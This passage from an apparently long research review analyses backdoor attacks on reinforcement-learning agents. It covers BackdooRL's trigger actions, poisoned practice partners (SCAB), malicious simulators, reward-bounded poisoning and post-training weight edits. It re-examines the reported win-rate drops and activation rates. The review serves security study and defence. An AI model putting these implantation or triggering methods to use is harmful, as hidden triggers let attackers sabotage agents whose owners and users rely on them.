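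Using an LSTM does not necessarily arouse suspicion. Guo and colleagues also used one for their benign Sumo agents, although their benign runners and blockers had feed-forward networks.

Memory also limits the attack, because it fades within hundreds of steps at most. The memory doesn't have to last as long if the policy fails quickly.

In the humanoid games, the failing policy needs 40 to 63 steps on average, well within the time the agent can remember the trigger. Once a humanoid has fallen, it is at a disadvantage whatever its network does next, so the trigger's effect can last even if the memory fades. The ant, however, has to keep losing on purpose for more than 200 steps, and it can start running again if the memory fades halfway through.

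This may be part of the reason ants seem to respond better to longer triggers. Guo and colleagues note that the trigger length set by the attacker is not always the most effective. They trained with 25-step triggers by default, but 40 steps worked best on ants. A longer trigger gives the agent more evidence and shortens the part of the game in which it must rely on memory.

### What Wang and colleagues measured and what they assumed

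The step counts and the basic success of the cloning were both measured. The networks learned the backdoor stably after about 150 epochs. They won roughly as often as normal agents when no trigger appeared, and 17 to 37 percentage points less often when one did. To check that the finished agent failed quickly, Wang and colleagues also looked at a random sample of 500 games, most of which lasted 60 to 70 steps. They do not say which games they sampled, but few can have been ant races, since the failing ant took 223 steps on average to fail.

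The case for memory is weaker. Wang and colleagues took the limits of LSTM memory from earlier work and did not measure how long their own agents remembered the trigger. They also did not train a feed-forward network on the same recordings, so their experiments do not show how much the LSTM contributed.

In a race, a network without memory might manage part of the task. An opponent that stands still for the first 25 steps stays about 25 steps behind, and an agent in these games observes its opponent's relative position, so the trigger's effect may remain visible long after the trigger ends. Wang and colleagues' bent-arm trigger would probably leave less visible evidence, and it also worked, but only on LSTM agents. Even that result does not show whether memory is necessary, because a humanoid may already be falling before the trigger ends.

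It is also uncertain how the network recognises the trigger. Wang and colleagues write that they "hope" it learns to do so from the trigger's effect on the observation. With the flag gone, the network receives only observations, so an agent that responds to the trigger must be responding to something in them. But the experiments do not show which part of the observation matters. It could be the position of the opponent's joints, the distance the opponent has fallen behind, or simply that the opponent is not moving like those in the clean recordings.

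An agent that relied on the last of these would fail against almost any unusual opponent, as Guo and colleagues' humanoid wrestlers did. A version of Gleave and colleagues' masking test could help separate the possibilities. A tester would hold the opponent's joint angles constant in the agent's input but let the opponent's position vary as usual. If the agent still failed, it could not be responding to the joints. Wang and colleagues did not run such a test.

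### Later agents made the same way

Much of the later research on defences depends on this construction. Guo and colleagues used it for all their trojan agents, poisoning at least 20% of the recorded games. Dozens of attempts failed for Sumo with ants, because the trojan ant mostly stood still and the games dragged on into ties. Wang and colleagues told them, when asked, that an ant is so stable that both agents stay where they are. Guo and Huang attack their agents with the same method, and so do Yu and colleagues in three of Wang and colleagues' four set-ups: You Shall Not Pass, Sumo and the ant version of Run to Goal.

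Chen and colleagues built ten trojan policies for each environment and also applied the method to a simulated mobile-phone network. The trojan agent there is a controller that assigns phones to base stations and sets transmission power. The attacker operates one of the phones, and the trigger is a sequence of signal measurements from it. This attacker has more direct control over the trojan agent's input than a wrestler does, because the controller's input is derived from such measurements. The method does not always produce a reliable backdoor. When Chen and colleagues sorted the controllers by how readily they responded to the trigger, the backdoor rarely activated in the least responsive group.

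They also describe the trojan policy slightly differently, dividing the states of the game into normal and triggered ones, and say that the policy therefore does not depend explicitly on history. This works only if the state includes a record of the trigger. In the robot games, the simulated physics keeps no record of an arm that was bent 30 steps ago, so the LSTM's memory would have to hold it.

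The shared construction also makes it harder to compare trojan and benign agents. Guo and colleagues trained their benign agents by reinforcement learning, some of them without memory, but all their trojan agents were cloned LSTMs. The two groups therefore differ in training method, and sometimes in network type, as well as in whether they contain a backdoor. Behavioural cloning is prone to errors in situations the recordings didn't cover, so a cloned agent might play badly against unusual opponents even without a backdoor.

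Yu and colleagues report that BackdooRL agents show an abnormally narrow spread of behaviour even without a trigger, and attribute this to the backdoor forcing the agent into a fixed strategy. The same doubt applies here, because a network that had copied a fixed expert might look similar without any backdoor.

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues report the natural control, an LSTM cloned from winning games alone. Some indirect evidence suggests that the poisoned games matter. In Run to Goal with ants, Wang and colleagues found that the trojan agent lost more often as the share of poisoned games in its training increased, and cloning alone would not produce that pattern.

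## How badly a triggered agent fails

The trojan ant lost more often when a larger share of games was poisoned, but that alone does not show how bad the failure is. In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, triggered agents still won 10% to 24% of their games, and in one of the four set-ups they lost less often than they did without the trigger. These results are less dramatic than Guo and colleagues' description of a trojan agent suffering "a catastrophic failure as soon as it sees the backdoor trigger action".

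### The main experiment

Wang and colleagues ran 1,000 games in each setting. The trojan agent faced either an opponent that performed the trigger or a normal one that never did. For comparison, they also ran games between two ordinary agents.

| Game | Setting | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | Trojan agent, trigger | 23.8% | 2.4% | 73.8% |
| | Trojan agent, no trigger | 49.9% | 5.1% | 45.0% |
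| | Ordinary agent | 51.0% | 3.0% | 46.0% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | Trojan agent, trigger | 9.9% | 69.3% | 20.8% |
| | Trojan agent, no trigger | 47.1% | 0.7% | 52.2% |
| | Ordinary agent | 47.4% | 1.4% | 51.2% |
| You Shall Not Pass (humanoids) | Trojan agent, trigger | 17.0% | 0.0% | 83.0% |
| | Trojan agent, no trigger | 49.9% | 0.0% | 50.1% |
| | Ordinary agent | 49.5% | 0.0% | 50.5% |
| Sumo (humanoids) | Trojan agent, trigger | 10.9% | 54.7% | 34.4% |
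| | Trojan agent, no trigger | 28.1% | 42.2% | 29.7% |
| | Ordinary agent | 35.5% | 34.4% | 30.1% |

The trigger lowered the win rate by 26.1 percentage points in the ant race, 37.2 in the humanoid race, 32.9 in You Shall Not Pass and 17.2 in Sumo. An agent's win rate cannot fall by more than its starting value, which was only 28% in Sumo.

Some researchers divide the drop by the starting value instead. *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which concerns teams of agents, defines the attack success rate as

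$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{|w_{\mathrm{bp}}-w_{\mathrm{cc}}|}{w_{\mathrm{cc}}}$$

where $w_{\mathrm{bp}}$ is the win rate of the backdoored system when the trigger appears and $w_{\mathrm{cc}}$ that of a clean system without it. With the numbers above, this gives 53% for the ant race, 79% for the humanoid race, 66% for You Shall Not Pass and 69% for Sumo. Sumo has the smallest drop in points but the second largest on this scale. A reader who meets "69%" in one paper and "17%" in another could easily think that the attacks differed greatly in strength.

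Part of the Sumo figure comes from the backdoor weakening the agent even when nobody triggers it. The untriggered trojan agent won 28.1% of games and the ordinary agent 35.5%. Over 1,000 games, that 7.4-point gap is about three and a half times the standard error of the difference. Wang and colleagues call the trojan agents' clean performance "comparable" to that of normal agents, which holds for the other three set-ups but is generous for Sumo.

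### When the trigger agent stops winning too

Wang and colleagues write that the trojan agent's losses rose by 4% to 33%, but in their table, losses in the humanoid race fell from 52.2% to 20.8%, while ties rose from 0.7% to 69.3%. They also argue that the extra ties count as damage because wins fell and losses rose, but in the humanoid race wins and losses both fell.

Whether the attack worked in the humanoid race depends on what the attacker wants. If the aim is to stop the trojan agent from winning, this game is the attack's best result. Both agents receive the same penalty for a tie as for a defeat, so counting only the reward for the result, the trojan agent's average score fell from −58 to −802. But the trigger agent's average score also fell, from +44 to −584, and its win rate fell from 52.2% to 20.8%, so an opponent who wanted to win the race would have done better to run normally.

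The attacker gets both results in the ant race and You Shall Not Pass, where the opponent's win rate rose by 28.8 and 32.9 points respectively. In Sumo it rose by only 4.7 points, a little over twice the standard error of the difference, and most of the damage to the trojan agent took the form of ties.

Wang and colleagues do not explain the ties in the humanoid race. Nothing in the failing policy's training favors a defeat over a tie, but a tie also requires the trigger agent to miss its own finish line. It may lose its balance when it starts running again after standing still, or trip over the fallen trojan agent. A long delay cannot be the cause, since a pause of only five steps also produced ties in 84.8% of games.

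The experiment also lacks a useful control, an ordinary agent facing an opponent that performs the trigger. An ordinary agent would probably win more than its usual half of races against an opponent that paused at the start. If so, the triggered ant's 26-point drop from its normal win rate, to 23.8%, understates the damage.

### Trigger length, pattern and poisoning rate

Wang and colleagues tested triggers of five lengths, again over 1,000 games each. Each cell gives the trojan agent's win rate, then its tie rate.

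| Trigger length | Run to Goal (ants) | Run to Goal (humanoids) | You Shall Not Pass | Sumo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 40.9% / 3.0% | 11.2% / 84.8% | 27.8% / 0.0% | 15.9% / 81.3% |
| 10 steps | 31.7% / 3.1% | 14.9% / 84.6% | 19.9% / 0.0% | 8.7% / 86.8% |
| 30 steps | 16.5% / 5.2% | 0.0% / 85.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 10.0% / 57.9% |
| 50 steps | 17.4% / 4.6% | 0.0% / 95.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 9.1% / 55.7% |
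| 100 steps | 5.0% / 0.7% | 0.0% / 90.6% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 8.7% / 54.5% |

Longer triggers generally did more harm. The ant's win rate fell from 40.9% with a five-step trigger to 5.0% with a 100-step one. In You Shall Not Pass, the trojan agent lost all 1,000 games at every trigger length from 30 steps up. The humanoid runner also won no games from 30 steps up, but it lost at most 14.5% and tied nearly all the others. Wang and colleagues write that a longer trigger means a higher win rate, but the trojan agent's win rate falls, so they may mean the attacker's.

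In Sumo, lengthening the trigger beyond 10 steps barely changed the trojan agent's win rate, but the agent tied fewer games and lost more. It tied 86.8% of games and lost 4.5% with a 10-step trigger, and tied 57.9% and lost 32.1% with a 30-step trigger. A Sumo match is a tie if a wrestler falls before the two make contact, so longer triggers may have led to more losses by giving the wrestlers more time to touch before the trojan agent fell.

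Wang and colleagues do not state the trigger length used in their main experiment. Guo and colleagues give BackdooRL's default as 25 steps, which fits the win rates fairly well. In both races and You Shall Not Pass, the win rate in the main experiment lies between the rates for 10 and 30 steps, and in Sumo it is within sampling error of the 30-step rate. The tie rate in the humanoid race does not fit, because it is 69.3% in the main experiment but about 85% at both 10 and 30 steps.

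The damage also depended on the trigger movement. When the trigger agent shifted to the left, the trojan agent's win rate fell to 22.9% in the ant race, 2.9% in the humanoid race, 21.8% in You Shall Not Pass and 6.0% in Sumo. When the trigger agent bent its left arm, which only the humanoids can do, the win rate fell to 4.0% in the humanoid race, 0.0% in You Shall Not Pass and 3.7% in Sumo. The bent arm did more damage in all three humanoid games than standing still did in the main experiment, although Wang and colleagues do not say whether the triggers were equally long. Most Sumo games again ended in ties, 85.5% with the shift and 89.0% with the bent arm.

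They varied the poisoning rate only in the ant race.

| Result for the triggered ant | 10% poisoned | 20% poisoned | 30% poisoned | 40% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins | 44.2% | 40.7% | 32.6% | 26.0% |
| Ties | 3.0% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% |
| Losses | 52.5% | 57.8% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

At a poisoning rate of 10%, the triggered ant won about six percentage points less often than the untriggered ant in the main experiment, an effect few people would call catastrophic. Even at a poisoning rate of 40%, the triggered ant won slightly more often than its 23.8% win rate in the main experiment, so the two experiments must have differed in something besides the poisoning rate. The most likely difference is trigger length, since the ant's 40.7% win rate at a poisoning rate of 20% almost exactly matches its win rate with a five-step trigger.

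Wang and colleagues add that a higher poisoning rate makes the backdoor less stealthy. This is plausible, because a network trained to imitate more deliberate defeats may be more likely to lose on purpose even without the trigger. They do not report how often these four ants won without the trigger, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### Two later versions of the attack

Two groups rebuilt the attack in 2026 to test defences, and their results for undefended agents provide an independent check. The table gives the win rate without the backdoor in effect, then with it. Yu and colleagues built trojan agents for three of the four set-ups and played 1,000 rounds per result. Chen and colleagues report both win rates only for the humanoid race.

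| Game | Wang and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 49.9% → 23.8% | 49.9% → 18.8% | |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 47.1% → 9.9% | | 47.0% → 34.7% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9% → 17.0% | 48.7% → 18.3% | |
| Sumo | 28.1% → 10.9% | 33.0% → 15.9% | |

Yu and colleagues came close to the original results from five years earlier. Their drops were 31.1 points in the ant race (originally 26.1), 30.4 in You Shall Not Pass (originally 32.9) and 17.1 in Sumo (originally 17.2). They report spreads of 1.0 to 2.6 points around their figures and say they evaluated several policies per task to allow for differences between training runs. The size of the effect looks fairly reliable for these three set-ups.

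In the humanoid race, by contrast, Chen and colleagues' triggered agents won 34.7% of games, three and a half times as often as Wang and colleagues' original agent. The trigger lowered their win rate by 12.3 points, compared with 37.2 for the original.

Chen and colleagues' mixture of triggers could explain part of this gap. Some of their ten trojan policies had hand-designed triggers, such as a bent limb, and others had random action sequences. Wang and colleagues used a single trigger, standing still. If some of the ten policies responded only weakly to their triggers, as some of the mobile-network controllers did, they would raise the average win rate.

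The poisoning rate may also matter. Chen and colleagues poisoned 20% of their training games, and at that rate Wang and colleagues' agent won 40.7% of its games in the ant race. But Guo and colleagues say they used at least 20% to get the strongest attack, so a rate of about 20% does not by itself make a backdoor weak.

The two groups also measured the drop from different baselines. Wang and colleagues compared a trojan agent with itself, with and without the trigger. Chen and colleagues' baseline of 47.0% comes from a benign agent that faced the same triggers. This supplies the control missing from the original experiment, at least for Chen and colleagues' mixture of triggers. A benign humanoid won about as often against a trigger agent as ordinary humanoids win against each other, so the triggers alone did not noticeably lower its win rate.

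None of these explanations has been tested, and the difference could also come from the strength of the opponents or from training. A BackdooRL-style trojan agent will probably win clearly less often when triggered, but the size of the drop is hard to predict.

### Immediate, total or harmful

People use "catastrophic" in several ways, and the evidence supports some of them better than others.

Guo and colleagues describe the failure as immediate in their abstract and in one caption, but their experiments show a delay. When the failing policy played against an opponent that moved at random, its accumulated reward dropped visibly below that of a normal policy only after about 40 steps, and they write that it seems hard to recognise the failing policy at the very first step. Elsewhere they state that the trojan agent "does not react immediately to the trigger". Their detection method therefore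 watches the agent for another 50 steps after a suspected trigger, and it worked best with a wait of that length.

This experiment measures how long deliberate failure takes to show up in the reward, not how long a trojan agent takes to recognise the trigger, because the policy was failing from the start. Chen and colleagues say that the backdoor activates as soon as the agent meets the trigger, but that the damage builds up over several steps as the agent drifts away from its normal behaviour. Guo and colleagues point out that an agent that takes longer to fail gives a human more time to notice and take control. A humanoid that falls in 50 steps leaves much less time than an ant that takes more than 200 steps to lose.

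Some triggered agents failed completely, such as the humanoids in You Shall Not Pass that lost 1,000 games out of 1,000, but only when the trigger lasted at least 30 steps or was a bent arm. Their true win rate is probably below 0.3%. In the main experiment, the triggered humanoid still won about one game in six, and Chen and colleagues' triggered runners won more than one in three.

How badly an agent fails can also mean how much harm it does in the world, which a win rate does not measure. In these games an agent loses 1,000 simulated points for falling, and a loss counts the same whether the agent collapsed at once or lost narrowly. Wang and colleagues name self-driving cars and trading systems as places where such an attack would matter, but they did not test either. The closest this literature comes to a measured accident is the ring-road experiment, in which a backdoored car ran into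 the attacker's car in simulation. The harm also depends on who relies on the agent. In cooperative games, one backdoored agent can make its whole team fail.

### Why an average can hide the failure

All the win rates above for triggered agents come from games in which the trigger appeared. An owner who keeps a record of the agent's results sees something else, an average over every game. If the trigger appears in a fraction $f$ of games and lowers the win rate by $\Delta$ in those games, the average win rate is

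$$\bar{w}=w_{\mathrm{clean}}-f\,\Delta$$

Take the trojan ant, with $w_{\mathrm{clean}}=49.9\%$ and $\Delta=26.1$ points, and suppose that the trigger appears in one game in 1,000. The average win rate falls by 0.026 points, to 49.87%. Over 1,000 games, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.499\times 0.501}{1000}}\approx 1.6\ \text{points}$$

which is about 60 times as large as the change. The owner would need roughly 3.7 million games just to bring the standard error down to the size of the effect. Looking at individual results would not help much either. There is about a 63% chance that at least one of the 1,000 games contains the trigger, but the ant loses or ties half of its ordinary games anyway, so one more defeat is not remarkable.

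A backdoor's frequency depends on how often an opponent chooses to perform the trigger, and an opponent who knows the trigger can perform it in every game. This calculation is therefore less reassuring than it would be for an ordinary fault, such as a robot stumbling badly in one game in 1,000 for reasons unrelated to its opponents, which an owner could reasonably accept. If an opponent performed the trigger in every game, the ant's win rate would fall to 23.8%, a drop of about 16 standard errors over 1,000 games. The same agent can therefore average a 49.87% win rate one month and 23.8% the next without any change to its weights.

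An opponent can also choose the games in which it triggers the backdoor. *Fox in the Henhouse* describes a small additional network that takes the opponent's current observation as input and decides whether to start the trigger. The network is trained with a reward for the opponent's performance and a penalty for each step spent on trigger actions, so it learns to use the trigger sparingly. It can be trained separately and then added to any opponent, including one that had no part in planting the backdoor.

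## Implanting a trigger without running the victim's training

An opponent who knows the trigger can exploit a backdoor, but someone has to implant it first. In BackdooRL, whoever trains the agent does this, so the attack doesn't threaten people who train their own agents. Later researchers have studied which attacks do threaten them, mostly by reducing the attacker's privileges and testing whether the agent still learns a backdoor.

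### Taking away the rewards

Kiourti and colleagues describe an attacker who edits frames and rewards but does not change the learning algorithm. This attacker could be a contractor or an intruder on the training machine.

Edited rewards can reveal an attack. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, point out that every environment has a natural highest and lowest reward, and that training software often clips rewards outside a fixed range. They use a small example to show why this weakens older attacks. An honest action earns 1 point at every later step, for a discounted total of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, while the attacker's target action ends the game with no reward. If the attacker can give a reward of at most 1 point for the target action, the learner prefers the honest action whenever $\gamma$ is above one half. At $\gamma=0.99$,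 the honest action is worth 99 points and the target action at most 1.

Their attacker gets around the limit by editing the learner's stored games before the algorithm learns from them. Where an action turned out well, the attacker adds the trigger to the recorded observation and replaces the recorded action with the target action. The learner then attributes the original action's good outcome to the target action. In the example, the target action now appears to be worth $1+\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, one point more than the honest action. For an idealised version of the attack, Rathbun and colleagues prove that the target action is the best choice in every triggered state and that the attack does not change which policies are optimal in normal states. The practical version has to estimate which actions turned out well. At the higher of two poisoning rates, between 0.1% and 10% of time steps depending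 on the task, the trained agents took the target action in 100% of triggered states in five of seven tasks. The rate was 93.2% in a network-defence task and only 61.6% in a motorway-merging task, with a standard deviation of 23 points between runs. This attacker still needs to read and write the learner's data, so it is probably again someone with access to the training machine.

In many set-ups, a simulator's developer cannot see or change the reward, because the simulator only receives actions and returns the next state, and the owner's own code computes the reward. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack for this case called Daze. If the learner does not take the target action when the simulator shows the trigger, the simulator replaces the learner's actions with random ones for several steps. If the learner does take it, the simulation continues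 as if no trigger had appeared. Acting at random goes badly in almost any task, so the target action becomes the learner's best choice.

The guarantee roughly assumes that random behaviour is never part of an optimal policy. If so, every optimal policy for the tampered simulator takes the target action whenever the trigger appears, and is also optimal for the original simulator. The proof covers optimal policies, which real training only approximates, but trained agents still took the target action in most triggered states. With 1% of steps poisoned, the rate was 92.4% to 98.5% across three simulated robot tasks, and with 0.3% poisoned, it was 97.6% to 99.9% across four Atari games.

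Rathbun and colleagues also moved poisoned policies onto two real robots. When the trigger was present, one accelerated into another robot at a crossing, and the other, which was carrying a ball to a table, turned sharply, crashed and dropped it. They report success rates of 92.3% and 93.2% for these two tasks in simulation, and describe individual runs for the hardware tests. As a precaution, they suggest using simulators whose code the owner can read.

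### A practice partner that loses on purpose

In *Fox in the Henhouse*, the attacker does not even have the simulator and supplies only another agent for the learner to train with. That agent observes what any opponent would observe and can affect the learner only by making legal moves. The learner's owner writes the reward function, runs the training algorithm and keeps the weights private. Liu and colleagues call this a supply-chain backdoor attack, or SCAB. Their example is a company that trains a self-driving policy in traffic made up of someone else's driving agents.

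The supplied agent usually plays to win. Occasionally it performs the trigger, which in the main experiments is four steps of doing nothing. If the learner's next four actions match the response the attacker wants, the supplied agent loses on purpose until it has given away a set amount of reward, then goes back to playing to win. If the actions do not match, it keeps playing to win. The attacker cannot read the learner's actions directly, so a small network infers them from changes in the supplied agent's own observations. The network was more than 99.5% accurate in every game tested.

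Like BackdooRL, the attack needs a policy that loses quickly, but here the practice partner uses that policy. Liu and colleagues train the partner to give away points even to an opponent that tries not to score. In Pong the partner avoids the ball, in Boxing it stops punching and moves its head into the other player's fist, and in Surround it steers into the nearest wall.

This is what they mean by an implicit reward. A simplified calculation shows when it works. Suppose that the wanted response takes $g$ steps and costs the learner $c$ in lost reward, and that the deliberate losing which follows is worth $G$. In training, the response is better than normal play by

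$$\gamma^{g}G-c$$

so the algorithm will tend to learn it whenever this is positive. After training the payment stops, and each response simply costs the agent $c$. The learner made no error during training, because the response really did pay. Nobody tampered with the reward function either, and every reward lies within its natural range. This matters for defence, since, as Yu and colleagues note, methods that look for unusual rewards can miss a backdoor whose rewards look normal.

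The planted behaviour also differs from BackdooRL's. The SCAB agent performs a fixed sequence of actions (four idle steps in Boxing and Surround, four moves down in Pong) and then returns to normal play. It does not need to remember the trigger for long. However, a single trigger does limited damage, so an opponent has to repeat the trigger to win.

Liu and colleagues do not guarantee that a learner will acquire the response. They cite earlier work showing that, without direct access to training, it is computationally intractable (NP-hard) to determine whether an attacker can force a chosen policy on a learner, even in small problems.

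### Checking the headline numbers

*Fox in the Henhouse* states in its abstract that poisoning 3% of training experience activates over 90% of triggered actions and cuts the victim's average return by 80%. Those figures describe the best cases. The experiments covered three two-player Atari games and two learning algorithms, PPO and Deep Q-Network (DQN), which learns the value of each action and picks the one with the highest value. The victim's network was either a convolutional network with no memory, which saw the ten most recent frames, or an LSTM.

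In the table, the activation rate is the share of randomly timed triggers that produced the full planted response. The loss of return is how much lower the return was in games where the opponent spent 30% of its steps on trigger actions than in games without triggers.

| Game and algorithm | Activation, no memory | Loss of return, no memory | Activation, LSTM | Loss of return, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
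| Pong, PPO | 34.4% | 39% | 48.0% | 74% |
| Pong, DQN | 31.4% | 34% | 39.0% | 61% |
| Boxing, PPO | 35.0% | 35% | 91.3% | 84% |
| Boxing, DQN | 33.8% | 28% | 86.5% | 66% |
| Surround, PPO | 67.3% | 44% | 83.2% | 92% |
| Surround, DQN | 53.4% | 37% | 84.4% | 86% |

Activation passed 90% in one of the twelve cases, and the loss of return passed 80% in three. The losses also depend on frequent triggering. When the opponent spent 5% of its steps on the trigger, the Boxing agent trained with PPO and an LSTM lost 9% of its return instead of 84%.

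Even the lower activation rates reflect a real effect, at least in some games. In Surround, the trojan agent produced the four idle steps at a rate of only 0.7% against a normal opponent. Pong is harder to judge, because a paddle often has good reason to move down four times in a row and Liu and colleagues give no activation rate for a clean agent. They report a clean agent's return against an opponent that performs the trigger, a comparison missing from BackdooRL's main experiment. In Pong, that return rose slightly, from 18.9 to 19.4, as triggers took up more of the opponent's time, so the trigger did not hurt an agent without the backdoor.

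The networks without memory also learned the backdoor, though less reliably than the LSTM in every pairing. Ten frames are enough to hold both a four-step trigger and a four-step response, so the LSTM's advantage probably doesn't come from remembering those steps. Liu and colleagues suggest that networks with better long-term memory are better at linking the response to the reward that comes later.

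In the published algorithm, the 3% is the chance that the supplied agent begins the trigger at each step of ordinary play. Ordinary play would then last about 33 steps on average, followed by four steps of trigger and at least one of watching. At least 13% of all steps, rather than 3%, would involve the attack, before counting the deliberate losing.

In Boxing with PPO and an LSTM, a BackdooRL-style agent built with the same trigger and response as SCAB had an activation rate of 93.6%, and its return fell from 81.3 to 14.3 with heavy triggering. The SCAB agent reached 91.3%, and its return fell from 82.6 to 13.1. The pixel-block attack of Kiourti and colleagues did better than both, with 99.1% and a fall from 85.3 to 6.7. On that evidence, the attacker loses very little by not controlling training. But SCAB works best in Boxing, and "3%" means something different for each method: 3% of recorded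 games for BackdooRL, 3% of modifications for the pixel block and a 3% chance per step for SCAB.

Liu and colleagues also claim that an owner would see nothing unusual during training, but their evidence for this is weaker than they suggest. With a 1% trigger chance, average returns matched clean training in all three games, but games of Surround lasted 1,837 steps on average instead of 1,241, a gap far outside the reported confidence intervals. With a 3% chance, the memoryless Pong agent's return against a normal opponent fell from 18.9 to 15.3, while its activation rate was 34.4%, almost the same as the 33.4% with a 1% chance, so an attacker in that game would do better to trigger less often.

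Performance without the trigger fell much more in Simple Push, a two-player game with continuous actions. The activation rate was 78.0%, but the agent's average return without any trigger dropped from −24.4 to −42.7. An owner with a clean agent for comparison would notice the drop.

Lengthening the trigger had a different effect than in BackdooRL. In Surround, doubling the pause to eight steps raised the activation rate from 83.2% to 86.5%, but under heavy triggering the trojan agent's return was 6.5, compared with 0.7 for the four-step pause. An opponent that pauses 30% of the time can fit in only half as many eight-step pauses, and each one still makes the trojan agent idle for only four steps. The choice of movements also affected activation. In Pong, moving up three times worked as a trigger 65.1% of the time, while up, up, down worked only 14.5% of the time.

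### Who could supply the partner

SCAB makes a backdoor easier to implant, but it requires an owner who trains against outside agents. Liu and colleagues cite 2.6 billion downloads of pre-trained models from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, but that figure covers models of every kind and gives little indication of how many people download opponents to train against. Bansal and colleagues trained their wrestlers and runners against older versions of their opponents, all from the same project, so an outside agent could enter training only if someone added it.

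The supplied agent is also easier to inspect than a finished trojan agent. It has to switch between behaviours and keep count of the reward it has given away, which Liu and colleagues concede is slightly more than a plain neural network can do. The kind of rule that BackdooRL hides inside a single network is therefore visible in its code. An owner who reads that code could find the rule, but one who trains against an agent built into a larger game environment may never look.

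It is not known how much the attack weakens when the partner is one of many. Liu and colleagues write that it survives training against diverse opponents, and they refer to two experiments. In a four-player version of Pong, one supplied agent on the opposing team produced an activation rate of 42.1%. In the other experiment, the victim trained further against normal players after the backdoor was in place. Neither tested an owner who mixes, say, twenty partners from twenty suppliers. The learner would then receive the reward in about a twentieth of the games, and might also come to recognise which partner gives it.

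### Changing the network afterwards

An attacker can also leave training alone and tamper with what the owner installs. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to do this. One of them, InfrectroRL, edits the weights of a finished policy and needs no training, validation or test data. It turns one neuron in each layer into a switch that stays inactive on normal input and steers the output to a chosen action when the trigger appears. The attacker could then upload the altered file to a public repository under a name much like the original's. Vyas and colleagues report that, across six Atari games, the attack rivals the best training-time attacks and evades two leading defences. They also give a theoretical guarantee about the policy's behaviour when no trigger is present.

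Their other attack, TrojanentRL, hides malicious code in the rollout buffer, the software that stores recent experience for the algorithm to learn from. If the owner retrains from scratch with the same buffer, the new policy picks up the backdoor too. Vyas and colleagues present this as an attack with much less access, which is true of how the attacker gets in. Once installed, though, the code alters observations and rewards inside the training loop, as the attacker of Kiourti and colleagues does.

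*TrojanTO* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025) also attacks finished models, but needs some data. Its targets are networks that learn from recorded games to predict the next action from a recent window of states and actions. The attacker retunes the finished network using 0.3% as many poisoned trajectories. Dai and colleagues found that changing rewards made no difference, since these networks copy actions and do not maximise reward, but that the choice of target action mattered a great deal. Setting every joint to the end of its range worked at least 99% of the time in three simulated robots, while setting every joint to zero worked between 11% and 78% of the time. Daze's robot simulations and SCAB's test in Simple Push both used target actions at the end of the range, so their success rates might be lower for subtler actions. However, Dai and colleagues tested a different kind of model, and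 nobody has compared target actions for the other two attacks.

### From edited inputs to movements

All of these attacks except SCAB and BackdooRL use observation triggers, and most of those involve a single agent. Chen and colleagues connect the two literatures by treating an observation trigger as a trigger action of length one, performed by an imaginary player who decides whether and where the patch appears. The basic ideas carry over. Daze penalizes the victim for the wrong response, while SCAB rewards it for the right one. In team games, Liu and colleagues also switch to penalties, making the supplied agent play badly when its partner fails to respond.

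The proofs carry over less well to triggers made of an opponent's actions. Rathbun and colleagues require that triggered states never occur in normal operation. An artificial flag added to the agent's input meets this requirement, but a legal movement by an opponent does not, because an innocent opponent can make it too. The learner then has to choose one response for two situations that look alike, and the best response depends on how often each occurs. The proofs for edited training data also assume that adding the trigger leaves the rest of the game unchanged, but an opponent that stands still for 25 steps changes it. Finally, they assume that the current state holds everything the agent needs, which is rarely true when the trigger is spread over many steps.

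Editing weights looks even harder to adapt to action triggers. The neuron switches respond to fixed values in chosen parts of one observation. A wrestler cannot set its opponent's inputs that exactly, and a switch that responds to a sequence of actions would have to use the network's memory. Simulator attacks seem easier to adapt, since a simulator that includes other agents could use one of their movements as the trigger. The robot experiments of Rathbun and colleagues are a partial step toward this, because the trigger appeared in the scene in front of a real camera.

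The success rates below measure different things. For attacks on single agents, they are the share of triggered states in which the agent takes the target action, while SCAB's rate counts only full sequences of four correct actions.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Trigger | Setting | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackdooRL (Wang and colleagues) | All of training | Trigger action | Two-player robot games | Win rate down 17 to 37 points |
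| Kiourti and colleagues | Observations and rewards during training | Observation trigger | Atari, one agent | In Breakout, a life lost after 24 frames instead of 723 |
| Rathbun and colleagues, bounded rewards | Stored training data, with rewards kept in their natural range | Observation trigger | Seven tasks, one agent | Target action in 62% to 100% of triggered states |
| Rathbun and colleagues, simulator | The simulator, without access to rewards | Observation trigger | Simulated robots, Atari, two real robots | Target action in 92% to 99.9% of triggered states, in simulation |
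| SCAB, from *Fox in the Henhouse* | A practice partner's legal moves | Trigger action | Three two-player Atari games | 31% to 91% activation; return down 28% to 92% with heavy triggering |
| Vyas and colleagues, TrojanentRL | One component of the training software | Observation trigger | Six Atari games | Reported to rival attacks during training |
| Vyas and colleagues, InfrectroRL | The finished weights | Observation trigger | Six Atari games | Reported to rival attacks during training and to evade two defences |
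| Dai and colleagues | The finished weights and a few trajectories | Observation trigger | Simulated robots, models trained on recorded games | 11% to 100% in preliminary tests, depending on the target action |

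## One trojan agent in a cooperating team

Most of the attacks in that table target a single agent and are judged by how much that agent's performance drops. In a cooperative game, several agents share one reward, so a trojan agent can make the whole team fail by neglecting its own task or by drawing its teammates away from theirs.

The usual testing ground is the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. Each learning agent controls one soldier, and the enemy soldiers normally follow a script. Teams learn to focus their fire, shooting at one enemy until it dies before turning to the next.

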